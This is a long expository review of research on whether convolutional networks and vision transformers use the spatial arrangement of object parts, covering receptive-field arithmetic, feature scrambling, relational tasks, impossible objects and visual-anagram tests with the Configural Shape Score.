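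VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, all with filters three units wide and a stride of one. Each block ends with a pooling layer two units wide with a stride of two.

| Block | Convolutions | Pixels added by each | Width after the convolutions | Width after pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 116 | 124 |
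| 5 | 4 | 32 | 252 | 268 |

Units in VGG-19's last convolutional layer have receptive fields 252 pixels wide, larger than the 224-pixel input, so limited receptive field size can't explain why the network recognized scrambled silhouettes. But the layer produces a map of 14 by 14 positions, and only the four in the middle have receptive fields that cover the whole image. A receptive field centred near a corner extends past the border and covers a square about 134 pixels wide, or 36% of the image.

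Even within its receptive field, a unit doesn't depend on all pixels equally. In a single row of pixels, two layers of three-unit filters give a unit a receptive field five pixels wide. Those pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the unit, so if all the weights were equal, the middle pixel would have three times the influence of the pixels at either end. Adding layers concentrates influence further toward the middle, so a network has to learn suitable weights before distant parts of an object can affect a unit much.

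### What the last layers do with position

Many newer networks, including ResNet-50, end with global average pooling. The last convolutional layer produces a list of feature values, or feature vector, for each position *p* in its map. The network averages these vectors and computes a weighted sum for each label. With *P* positions, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the score is:

score = *b* + *w* · (1/*P*) Σₚ *f*(*p*) = *b* + (1/*P*) Σₚ *w* · *f*(*p*)

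The network averages the evidence from each position, so rearranging the final feature vectors leaves every score unchanged. If four positions contribute 5, 0, 1 and 2 points towards "camel", the average is 2 in any order.

Permuting the image itself can change the network's output, because a unit whose receptive field covers both a hump and a leg can respond to the hump being above the leg. Global average pooling discards position, so the network must encode any arrangement before that step. BagNet's receptive fields are small, so it can use only arrangements within a patch.

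AlexNet and VGG-19 pass the final map to fully connected layers instead of averaging over positions. Each unit in the first of these layers has a separate weight for every value at every position. VGG-19's final map has 7 by 7 positions with 512 values each, or 25,088 values, and the next layer has 4,096 units, which makes about 103 million weights. A hump at the top left can therefore affect the scores differently from a hump at the bottom right, and permuting the vectors across positions would generally change the scores.

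Pooling over positions can't explain the behaviour of the two networks in the 2018 experiments, so the explanation must lie in the features and weights they learned. Training photographs show objects in many positions, which probably makes weights tied to one exact position less useful.

### Features in their true order or scrambled

Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them splits features and adds seams. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) avoided both problems by shuffling features inside the network (*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*).

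Researchers built five ResNet-type networks with different filter widths, so that units in the last convolutional layer had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. They trained the networks separately on three datasets: 75,471 hand-drawn sketches in 125 categories, 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. Accuracy rose with receptive field width and then levelled off. Width mattered much more for sketches than for animal photographs. An 11-pixel network with as many weights as the 227-pixel one did only slightly better than the ordinary 11-pixel network, so the advantage of wider fields didn't come mainly from having more weights.

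A wider receptive field might help a network without making it sensitive to arrangement. To test this, Farahat and colleagues froze each trained network, removed its pooling and output layers, and trained a second network on its features. The second network had four units with filters three positions wide. Added to the 11-pixel network, it extends the receptive field to 11 + 32 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 235 pixels, enough to cover the whole picture.

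In one version, the second network received the features in their true positions, and in another it received them in a scrambled order that was the same for every image. A third version had filters only one position wide, which added layers but couldn't combine neighbouring features. The researchers also tested second networks trained on the true order with scrambled input. They show the resulting changes in accuracy as graphs, and the table gives the direction and rough size of those changes.

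| Change | Sketches | ImageNet | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second network added, true order | large gain when the first network had a small receptive field | small gain | small gain |
| Second network added, filters one position wide | slight gain | slight gain | slight gain |
| Second network added, trained on scrambled order | smaller gain, for the 11- and 23-pixel networks | no gain | no gain |
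| Trained on true order, tested on scrambled order | very large loss | intermediate loss | fairly small loss |

The comparison between the two training orders is the most useful one because both second networks had the same design and frozen features, and both could adapt to the order they received. The true order helped more, so the network trained on it must have used information about which features were adjacent. On photographs, part of the benefit could come from simpler regularities. For example, several adjacent patches of fur are better evidence of an animal than one stray patch. Sketches have no fur, so this explanation doesn't work well for them.

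The losses during testing are weaker evidence, because a scrambled map is unlike anything the second network was trained on. But scrambling only among neighbouring positions did much less harm, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the damage.

### Zebras and water towers

Scrambling affected some ImageNet categories much more than others. Farahat and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each category, which combines the share of its images that the network labels correctly with how often the network is right when it gives that label. They then divided the score after scrambling by the score before, so a ratio near 1 means that scrambling hardly changed the network's performance on that category.

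With the 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet categories the network had classified reliably. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most. The animal collection had a much narrower range, from 0.61 to 0.96. A collection with more categories tends to have more extreme values, but chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large.

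The same network can therefore depend on arrangement for one label and hardly at all for another. This fits the suggestion from 2018 that networks learn to rely on the coats of animals but less on the surfaces of artifacts. This difference between labels also means that studies using different objects can reach different conclusions about the same network.

The categories most sensitive to scrambling also gained most from wide receptive fields. The 227-pixel network did significantly better than all four narrower ones on the 20 most sensitive categories, but had no significant advantage over the 95-pixel network on the 20 least sensitive. The 11-pixel network tended to represent jacamars much like bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which have similar colours and local features.

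### The smallest patch that is enough

A network with wide receptive fields may not depend on the whole object. Farahat and colleagues measured how small a piece of each image a network could still classify correctly. They started with a correctly classified image and cut four overlapping pieces, one from each corner, each 75% as wide and high as the original. They then enlarged each piece to full size and tested it. If the network still gave the right label, they cut that piece the same way, continuing until the network misclassified all four new pieces.

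Networks with wide receptive fields could classify smaller pieces of an image than networks with narrow ones could, especially for sketches. After five cuts, a piece is 53 pixels wide and contains about 5.6% of the original image. The network with a 227-pixel receptive field could identify a zebra from its face or some stripes, while the one with an 11-pixel field needed more of the picture. Adding a second network with features in their true order narrowed this gap, but adding one trained on scrambled features did not.

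Farahat and colleagues think a wide network can combine fine features into a larger one, such as a face, that is reliable by itself, while a narrow network has only weaker features and needs more of them. On this account, the wide network uses the arrangement of features within a fragment and can then classify the image from that fragment alone.

Enlarging the pieces may have exaggerated the difference between the networks. When a 53-pixel piece is enlarged to 224 pixels, a detail 11 pixels wide becomes about 46 pixels wide, which still fits in one receptive field of the 227-pixel network but no longer fits in one of the 11-pixel network. The search also tests up to 1,024 pieces at the fifth level, so some may succeed by luck. In the animal collection, some images seemed recognizable from tiny pieces only because they belonged to categories that the networks tended to output when they couldn't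 identify the animal.

For sketches, widening the first network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, a square covering about 4.4% of the picture, had little further effect on accuracy. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks learn spatial arrangement, but only up to an intermediate scale, and found no evidence that they use the global shape of objects. The levelling off shows that larger arrangements add little accuracy, but the 227-pixel network might still use them where smaller ones would be enough.

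### Why training favours fragments of middling size

Training rewards correct labels, and features of intermediate size may be the best way to get them. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures show horses. The complete outline of a galloping horse matches 5 of them and no other pictures. A horse's head is visible in 35 of the horse pictures, and something similar appears in 3 of the others. A gentle curve appears in 45 of the horse pictures and 40 of the others. A classifier that answers "horse" whenever it detects its one feature gets 55 pictures right with the outline, 82 with the head and 55 with the curve.

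The numbers are invented, but Farahat and colleagues describe this trade-off, following work by Shimon Ullman and others. Very complex features are missing from too many examples of an object, while very simple ones appear in too many other objects. They also cite Malhotra, Dujmović, Hummel and Bowers (2022) for the related view that networks rely on local features more than global shape because they are optimized to classify objects.

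Singer and colleagues found that layers with random weights kept the match between photographs and drawings, which also points to training rather than architecture. Architecture can still change what training produces. Farahat and colleagues cite work by Evans, Malhotra and Bowers, who put a fixed set of edge filters in front of ordinary convolutional networks. The networks then did better on line drawings and silhouettes, perhaps because the filters removed much of the surface detail and left the later layers to rely on coarser features.

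### Tasks that only a relation can solve

A network trained on ImageNet or sketches can succeed by using contour fragments. In 2023, Baker and colleagues gave AlexNet and ResNet-50 three tasks in which the correct answer depended on a relation. One task was to decide whether two blob-like outlines had the same shape, regardless of size and position. Another was to decide whether a red dot lay inside or outside the only closed contour among many open fragments. The third was to decide whether a polygon marked with a red dot had more or fewer sides than a second polygon.

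Both networks were trained on ImageNet before being retrained. The first three rows show accuracy on held-out images of the kind used in retraining, and the last two on new kinds of shapes. Random guessing would give 50%.

| | Same or different | Inside or outside | More or fewer sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, only the last layer retrained | 54.4% | 51.0% | 84.4% |
| AlexNet, all layers retrained | 82.2% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
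| ResNet-50, all layers retrained | 56.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet (all layers), new shapes | 50–58% | 57–65% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, new shapes | 45–50% | 60–77% | 50% |

The abstract seems to attribute the 82.2% to restricted transfer learning, but the results section makes clear that it came from unrestricted learning.

People learned the same tasks from feedback on 150 images, without being told the rule. Six people did each of the first two tasks, and twelve did the third. They reached about 90% on "same or different", and in every task their accuracy on new shapes didn't differ significantly from that at the end of training. These groups are too small to rule out a modest drop, but a collapse like AlexNet's would have been obvious. Some people found the polygon task harder. One did well in training but poorly on the new polygons, which suggests they had memorized combinations of shapes,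 as a network might.

### What the networks may have learned instead

In the polygon task, the networks very likely relied on a local contour feature. The training images contained only regular triangles, squares and pentagons, whose corners measure 60, 90 and 108 degrees. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks used the angle of the corners near the dot. This angle would often be enough, because a triangle marked by the dot always has fewer sides than the other polygon, and a marked pentagon always has more. The networks would need information about the other polygon only when the dot marked a square.

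If all six combinations were equally common, a network that considered only the marked polygon would be right in four of them and could guess in the other two, for an average accuracy of 83.3%. AlexNet scored 84.4% with only its last layer retrained. The new polygons had 6, 8 or 10 sides, with corners of 120, 135 or 144 degrees, all wider than a pentagon's. A rule based on wide corners would label them all "more". The fully retrained AlexNet gave that label to all 100 images, and the version with only its last layer retrained gave it to 99.

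For the "same or different" task, the 20,000 training images contained only 20 shapes, which form 20 identical pairs and 190 pairs of different shapes. AlexNet could have learned responses to particular pairs, although the varied sizes and positions made this harder. The held-out images used the same 20 shapes, so AlexNet's 82.2% on them doesn't show that it had learned to compare shapes. The earlier paper *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) also found that networks eventually fail at visual relations when there is too much variety to memorize.

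ResNet-50's score of 56.0% is a different kind of failure, because the network never properly learned even the training task. Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's fully connected layers helped it relate distant features. They also mention studies in which ResNets did better than older networks on same-different tasks, so this result may depend on the details of training.

The results are less clear for enclosure, the task of judging whether a dot lies inside a closed contour. ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on contours somewhat more irregular than those in training, well above chance even with only 60 test images. Its score fell to about 60% when the contours were squares or when the closed contour was much larger. ResNet-50 evidently learned something that carried over to similar shapes, but not a general rule for enclosure. Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were judging how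 close the dot was to a contour. But when they moved the dot to every position in two images, AlexNet's errors didn't follow this pattern, and the researchers could not identify the network's strategy.

### Impossible objects

In *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021) used line drawings of solid objects, some of which could not exist in three dimensions. They made each impossible object by changing one place in a drawing of a possible one. Every corner still looked normal by itself, but the corners no longer fitted together into a solid.

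One study trained and tested six architectures, each once from random weights and once after ImageNet training. The drawings came in 40 pairs, and each run used 64 drawings for training and 16 for testing, with random rotations, mirroring and small changes of size. People classified 86.7% of drawings correctly after six practice trials. The best network, a ResNet-18 with ImageNet training, scored 67.7%.

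Even that score probably came from the wrong cue, because the impossible objects were slightly smaller and left more background. When Heinke and colleagues made the background areas more equal, all twelve networks scored between 45.6% and 54.5%. They also mapped which regions contributed to the networks' answers, and found that at most 23% of the activity fell on the part that made an object impossible. They didn't compare this with the part's share of the picture, so we can't tell whether 23% is low.

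The training may partly explain the failure. Two of the networks trained from random weights scored exactly 50.0% in all 20 runs, as a network would if it gave every drawing the same label. Such a network has learned nothing, so its failure is weak evidence of what its architecture could do with more examples. One of the journal's reviewers also questioned whether 64 drawings were enough. But the networks were highly accurate when local features in line drawings were sufficient to separate the classes, so a small training set can't be the whole explanation.

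Heinke and colleagues argued against using a much larger training set because people can do the task without special training. This is reasonable for comparing ordinary networks with people, but it leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn the distinction with more data. People also knew what "possible" and "impossible" meant, while the networks had to learn this from the labels. The task is also harder than detecting the arrangement of an animal's parts, because it requires interpreting a flat drawing as a solid object.

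### Larger training sets

All of these networks were trained on ImageNet or on less data. Pajot and colleagues compared how people and a wide range of newer networks represent eleven four-sided figures, from squares to irregular quadrilaterals. They measured how easily people could pick out one figure among others, and how much the networks' internal activity differed between figures. In the best networks, these differences correlated with the human results at nearly 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

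Every network trained on the largest dataset, about two billion captioned images, did better than this list of properties, and every network trained on the standard ImageNet set did worse. Training set size predicted similarity to people far better than architecture did, and the number of parameters had no measurable effect. Among vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, architecture no longer made a significant difference.

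This resembles what Lonnqvist and colleagues found with broken contours, and it has the same weakness, because larger collections also contain more kinds of image. Pajot and colleagues also chose the layer of each network that best matched people. A close match does not require global shape, because a right angle is a local contour feature, although whether two opposite sides are parallel depends on the relation between separate contours.

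### Where the evidence conflicts

Farahat and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the claim that networks can't represent spatial relations. Much of the conflict disappears when one separates learning from generalization. Farahat and colleagues tested their networks on new examples from the collections used in training. Baker and colleagues also found high accuracy under those conditions, up to 99.8% for enclosure. Their networks' accuracy dropped steeply on new kinds of shapes, which Farahat and colleagues didn't test in their feature-scrambling study.

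*Learning Spatial Relations with a Standard Convolutional Neural Network* also reports success in training ordinary convolutional networks to name items of clothing and their positions, such as trousers to the left of a shirt. The networks were more than 80% accurate on test data.

Baker and colleagues found no evidence that networks learn abstract relations, which hold regardless of what the parts are. But recognizing a camel requires only concrete relations between specific parts, such as its hump, legs and neck. A network could fail every "same or different" test and still use the arrangement of those parts. Recognizing a dog made of rectangles comes closer to requiring abstract relations.

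The two groups disagree about the local contour feature hypothesis. If networks ignored how features are arranged, the true order of the features should not have helped with sketches, but it did. How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on how large a local feature can be. A 47-pixel square can show an animal's head, including where its ears are. The scrambled silhouettes of 2018 left fairly large parts whole, so they don't favour the original hypothesis over the one Farahat and colleagues propose.

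Baker and colleagues suspected in 2023 that convolution is poorly suited to abstract relations and that larger networks might not overcome this. Farahat and colleagues instead blame the task of naming objects, which gives a network little reason to go beyond fragments. For concrete relations, the evidence favours training as the explanation, since ResNet-50 learned to detect both enclosure and scrambled owls once its training required it. For abstract relations, neither group has run the decisive test, which would be to train the same network on thousands of different shapes instead of 20 and measure whether accuracy on entirely new kinds of shapes catches up with accuracy on familiar ones.

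## Pairs of images that share their parts but show different objects

Scrambled silhouettes, Frankenstein silhouettes and shuffled photographs all show broken objects, and if a network still names them correctly, that is a sign it ignores how the parts are arranged. Doshi and colleagues instead made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form one animal in one order and a different animal in another. A network must be sensitive to the order of the pieces to name both animals correctly.

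### One set of pieces, two animals

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. A network guided by a text prompt estimates which part of the current image is noise. Each prompt describes a painting of a particular animal in simple black paint on a grey background.

To make a wolf that is also an elephant, the program makes two estimates at every step. The first uses the image as it stands and the wolf prompt. For the second, the program cuts the image into a 4 by 4 grid, rearranges the squares in an order it chose at random beforehand, and uses the elephant prompt. It then moves the squares of the second estimate back to where they came from and adds the two estimates together:

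ε = ε(*z*, wolf) + Π⁻¹ ε(Π*z*, elephant)

Here *z* is the noisy image, Π rearranges the squares and Π⁻¹ puts them back. Removing this combined noise makes the image slightly more like a wolf in the first arrangement and slightly more like an elephant in the second. The finished image is 256 pixels wide, so each square is 64 pixels wide. The same dark curve might be the edge of the wolf's ear and part of the elephant's foot.

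Both orders of the parts produce a complete animal, so the method largely avoids the false edges that appear in shuffled photographs. The nine animals are a bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Choosing a first and a second animal from these gives 72 pairs (9 × 8).

### Scoring the two pictures together

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. For *N* pairs, where *f* is the model's answer, *x* a picture and *y* its correct label:

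CSS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ⁽¹⁾) = *y*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ and *f*(*x*ᵢ⁽²⁾) = *y*ᵢ⁽²⁾]

The bracket equals 1 if both answers are correct and 0 otherwise. Random guessing among nine animals gets both right one time in 81, or 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72.

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from the 16 pieces of the wolf and elephant pair, and the total is 14 points for "wolf" and 11 for "elephant". Rearranging the pieces doesn't change the totals, so the classifier answers "wolf" for both images and fails the pair. If the totals favoured "elephant", it would answer "elephant" for both and still fail. A classifier that only counted the contents of the pieces would therefore score zero, even if it named half of all the images correctly.

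Suppose the classifier also gives "elephant" six points when one particular piece lies directly below another, which happens only in the second order. It still labels the first picture "wolf" by 14 to 11, but it labels the second "elephant" by 17 to 14, so the pair counts. Becoming less responsive to texture would not have made the pair count.

### Scores for 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models and, for comparison, a few untrained networks. They estimated the human score in a small laboratory experiment. Participants saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, then visual noise for half a second, and then chose one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score. The paper shows that score as a line on a chart but doesn't give its value or the number of participants.

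The paper prints scores for only some of the models. The numbers of pairs in the table follow from the percentages.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-9 (convolutional) | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 (convolutional) | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 (convolutional) | 61.3% | 4 | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | not given | 12 | 16.7% |
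| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained with captions | not given | 56 | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 models are about equally accurate on ImageNet photographs, but the one trained with captions named both animals in 56 pairs, compared with 17 for the one trained on labels. ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well a model distinguishes objects by the arrangement of their parts.

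The convolutional networks matter most for the local contour feature hypothesis, but the paper includes AlexNet, VGG-16, the CORnets and modern networks such as ConvNeXt only in its chart. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same 86 models, reports that convolutional networks and transformers both fail when trained on labels, even when their accuracy matches that of the successful models.

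Saying that ResNet-50 failed is a little too strong. It missed five pairs out of six, but it got 12 right. Guessing would get about one pair right and counting the contents of the pieces would get none, so the network was using some difference between the two orders.

### Why a high shape bias doesn't help

Training on repainted images, adversarial training and sparsity (keeping only the most active units in each layer) all raise the usual shape-bias measure, but Doshi and colleagues found that they raise the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. Across all the models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

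In an earlier study, *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) measured the size of such effects differently. They compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its responses to altered copies. Their index is the average similarity when the photograph is moved, rotated or resized, minus the similarity when its tiles are shuffled. A perfect score is 1.

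| Training method | Change in shape bias | Change in configural index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repainted images (ResNet-50) | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial training (ResNet-50) | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Diffusion-guided training (AlexNet) | +0.382 | +0.045 |
| Sparsity | +0.468 | −0.05 |

All 92 models in the 2024 study, including the transformers, had a low or modest index. However, only seven of them were transformers, and the index also drops when a network responds differently to a rotated photograph, which has little to do with ignoring how parts are arranged. The anagrams avoid the rotation problem because every animal is upright.

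The shape-bias measure in the 2025 paper already includes a correction for accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains why the original needs one: a model can get a high shape bias by classifying a few images by shape and answering nonsense on the rest. The corrected version is:

√(shape / (shape + texture)) × √(shape / all trials)

The corrected measure still depends on the number of texture answers. If a network's shape answers stay at 20 in 100 trials while its texture answers fall from 80 to 20, the corrected measure rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

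### Blocking communication between patches

A vision transformer produces its label from the class token, a summary of information from all the patches. Doshi and colleagues tested which exchanges between patches mattered by blocking some of them in one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps, counting steps across and down, and in the other, only on patches further away. The class token could still draw on every patch.

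In DINOv2-B/14, letting patches attend only to their near neighbours in the middle layers sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score and changed the class token. The same restriction had less effect in early and late layers. Blocking attention to near neighbours instead had little or no effect in any layer. Blocking attention between distant patches in all layers before or after a given point, in four sizes of DINOv2, also showed that the middle layers contributed most.

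The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant exchanges. Its class token changed less and its score fell less, but the change in the class token is better evidence because the score started at 17 pairs and so had less room to fall.

Patches that count as "distant" in this experiment can be fairly close together. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a patch limited to two steps in each direction draws on an area at most 70 pixels across. Each piece of the anagram is 64 pixels wide, so a patch near the edge of a piece couldn't draw on the far side of the same piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate neighbourhood, but it doesn't show that information has to travel across the whole animal. Blocking only exchanges longer than, say, 100 pixels would test that more directly.

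The paper also doesn't report how the same restrictions affect accuracy on ordinary photographs. If accuracy fell just as much there, the restrictions would have impaired recognition in general, not just sensitivity to arrangement.

### How the representation changes from layer to layer

Doshi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, measuring how similarly each layer responded to the two pictures in a pair. They used three kinds of pairs, with 60 of each. The first kind had the same pieces but different animals, the second had different pieces but the same animal, and the third shared neither.

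In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses. Just past the middle of the network, two pictures of the same animal began to produce more similar responses than two unrelated pictures, and by the end, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses in every layer. Showing the same animal increased similarity only slightly, and only in the final layers.

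This agrees with the scores but isn't entirely independent of them, because a model that gives different labels to the two pictures in a pair must represent them differently by its last layer. The point in the network where the difference appears is more informative.

*When Models See Wholes* proposes an explanation for the change. Doshi and colleagues separated information about each patch's position from information about its content and traced both through the layers. In high-scoring models, the deeper layers preserved the layout of positions, while each patch's content came to reflect its surroundings. A network that loses position information before combining the patches cannot use their arrangement.

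How a transformer encodes position also affects the score. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each place in the image, scored 23.6%. Label-trained versions that instead encode the distance between patches scored 38.9%, or 51.4% with rotary position embedding. The paper doesn't say whether the rest of the training was the same, so some of the gain may have another cause. But 51.4% is well over half of SigLIP's score, which casts some doubt on the claim that label-trained transformers fail.

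### Clues at the joins

The two pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, but the pieces are joined differently. Where two pieces meet, they can form a new local feature, such as the corner of an eye. A network could use these features to tell the pictures apart without detecting the animal's overall shape.

Doshi and colleagues used the BagNets to test for this. A BagNet can detect features at a join, but only within a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The three networks got two, one and four pairs right, so very small clues at the joins evidently aren't enough. (Random guessing would get four or more pairs right about one time in 80, so BagNet-33 may have found a few.)

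A network could pass this control without using the animal's whole shape. Two neighbouring pieces form a rectangle 128 pixels long, and recognizing a face from that rectangle would be enough. Such a network would be sensitive to arrangement, but only at the intermediate scale that Farahat and colleagues found in convolutional networks. Their networks, with receptive fields 47, 95 and 227 pixels wide, would be well suited to testing how much of the animal a model's receptive field has to cover.

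The BagNets may also have failed because they couldn't recognize the paintings at all, in which case their scores would be near zero whatever the joins contained. BagNet-17 performed at chance even on plain silhouettes in Jarvers and Neumann's experiment. Doshi and colleagues do report that models with low scores can name single pictures from the set, but they give no figures for this.

### Other weaknesses in the test

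The missing accuracies on single pictures matter for all the models because they would help to separate poor recognition of paintings from insensitivity to how the parts are arranged. Suppose two networks each name half of the individual pictures correctly. The first ignores arrangement and gives the same answer to both pictures in every pair, so it scores zero. The second is bad at recognizing paintings but gets each picture right or wrong independently of its partner, so it scores about 25%. ViT-B/16's score of 23.6% would fit a network of the second kind.

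Paintings may well favour some models. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were trained on captioned web images, which probably included far more art than the training data for ResNet-50 and the label-trained ViT.

The models also produced their answers in different ways. SigLIP compared each picture with text prompts for the nine animals. The ImageNet classifiers had to use their own labels, so Doshi and colleagues took the highest score within each group of labels. Eleven labels count as "lizard" and only three as "rabbit", which gives "lizard" more chances to get the top score. Athreya and Malladi's results on silhouettes had already shown how much a ResNet-50 can improve when its internal values are turned into an answer differently.

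Two smaller details weaken the claim that the pieces are identical. Before testing, the researchers cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels per side, which removes about 23% of its area. A piece in a corner loses 44% of its area and one in the middle loses nothing, so a piece that moves from the middle to a corner no longer has the same content, though much of what it loses is probably grey background. The paper also mentions "rearranging and rotating" the pieces at one point, although its description of the method includes only rearranging. Any rotation would change the direction of every edge in a piece, which a network could easily detect.

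This problem is worse in anagrams made by rotating a whole picture. A human study, *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used pairs in which one picture was the other rotated by 90 degrees, and found that people processed animate and inanimate objects differently. The two pictures in a pair have the same pixels, but vertical edges in one are horizontal in the other.

The number of pairs is a smaller concern, because Doshi and colleagues made a second set of 1,440 pairs and the models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99. But both sets come from the same generator and use the same style, so the correlation doesn't show that the results would hold for photographs or for artifacts. The paper also doesn't describe a check that every picture shows the intended animal. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) used the same generator to make 100 pictures that show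 a duck or a rabbit depending on their angle, and had a separate model name the animal five times at each angle to test whether each picture showed the intended animal.

Models with high scores also did better on several other tests, including recognizing noisy images (a correlation of 0.81) and relying on the object instead of its background (0.76). Shape bias had weaker correlations with these results (0.62 and 0.32). We can't conclude that sensitivity to arrangement caused the other abilities, since models with more training data tend to improve at many things at once.

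### A convolutional network that notices arrangement

Models rank differently on the odd-one-out test introduced by Wen and colleagues, in which an observer picks the intact photograph over two scrambled versions of it. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to more models. Among networks trained on ImageNet labels, transformers were not clearly better than convolutional networks. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored 62.1%.

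A version of ConvNeXt trained to fill in hidden parts of images scored much higher. Its internal activity also separated objects from their backgrounds across 1,495 photographs, which bears on the suspicion that convolutional networks cannot assign figure and ground. Further training on labels lowered the odd-one-out scores of both convolutional networks and transformers. Li and colleagues suggest that training networks to name objects favors local cues over the arrangement of parts.

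Two of their results conflict with the anagram study. Models trained to fill in hidden patches did better than DINOv2 on the odd-one-out test, whereas Doshi and colleagues rank DINOv2 near the top and consider filling in patches insufficient by itself. Keeping only the most active 20% of units raised the ordinary ConvNeXt's odd-one-out score from 62.1% to 88.1%, but sparsity did not improve the Configural Shape Score.

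The conflict over DINOv2 may come partly from the classifiers. Doshi and colleagues needed labels from every model, so they used versions of the patch-filling models with fine-tuned classifiers. In the other study, training on labels lowered sensitivity. The sparsity results also involve different networks; the anagram study tested sparse versions of AlexNet and VGG-16.

But the tests also measure different things. A network can detect that a photograph is scrambled without using arrangement to name the object, as Wen and colleagues' ResNet-50 did. It may not even need arrangement to detect the scrambling. Li and colleagues found that some early layers of label-trained transformers reached almost 100%, although the anagram analysis suggests that early layers mostly respond to the pieces. These layers could plausibly be detecting traces left by the scrambling program. I therefore give the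 anagrams more weight as evidence about recognition.

### Vision-language models

Many vision-language models process pictures with an image network trained with captions, the kind that did best on the anagrams, but their answers may not depend on what that network detects. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an essential part from pictures of familiar objects and found that ten such models tended to report the part as present. Asking for more reasoning or giving the models image tools helped little. The study tests parts rather than their arrangement, but it shows that a correct description can come from expectation.

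*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) includes a task closer to the anagrams. Six shapes are built from the same basic parts, and the task is to find the one whose parts are joined differently from the other five. Sizes and orientations vary, so matching the pictures directly doesn't work. Unlike naming a painted wolf, the task can't be solved from memory of familiar animals, so it is a useful addition to the Configural Shape Score for newer models.

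### What follows for convolution

The top models in the anagram ranking are all transformers, but this doesn't show that convolution prevents a network from using the arrangement of parts. The high-scoring transformers learned from captions or by DINOv2's method, in which a network learns to match its output for a small crop of an image to another network's output for a larger view. None of the tested convolutional networks were trained in either way. Some of the ResNets learned from very large datasets, so the comparison accounts for the amount of data better than for the training method.

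When the training is similar, the difference nearly disappears. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right and the label-trained ViT-B/16 got 17, a gap that chance could easily produce. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) also found the same failure in both architectures. ResNets and transformers could tell closed squares from squares with a one-pixel gap in small images, but fell to guessing once the images passed a certain size. Larger models and more data only delayed the collapse. (A one-pixel gap is itself a local feature, so this failure may be due to lost detail rather than to a problem with global shape.)

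The results for position codes suggest that architecture matters to some extent, since changing how a transformer represents distance may have doubled its score. A convolutional network has no position code to change, and it might need another way to preserve the parts' positions until it has combined them. Training a ConvNeXt and a transformer on the same captions and comparing them on the anagrams would test the effect of architecture directly. OpenAI released caption-trained ResNets alongside its first CLIP transformers, so a rough version of this comparison would require no new training.
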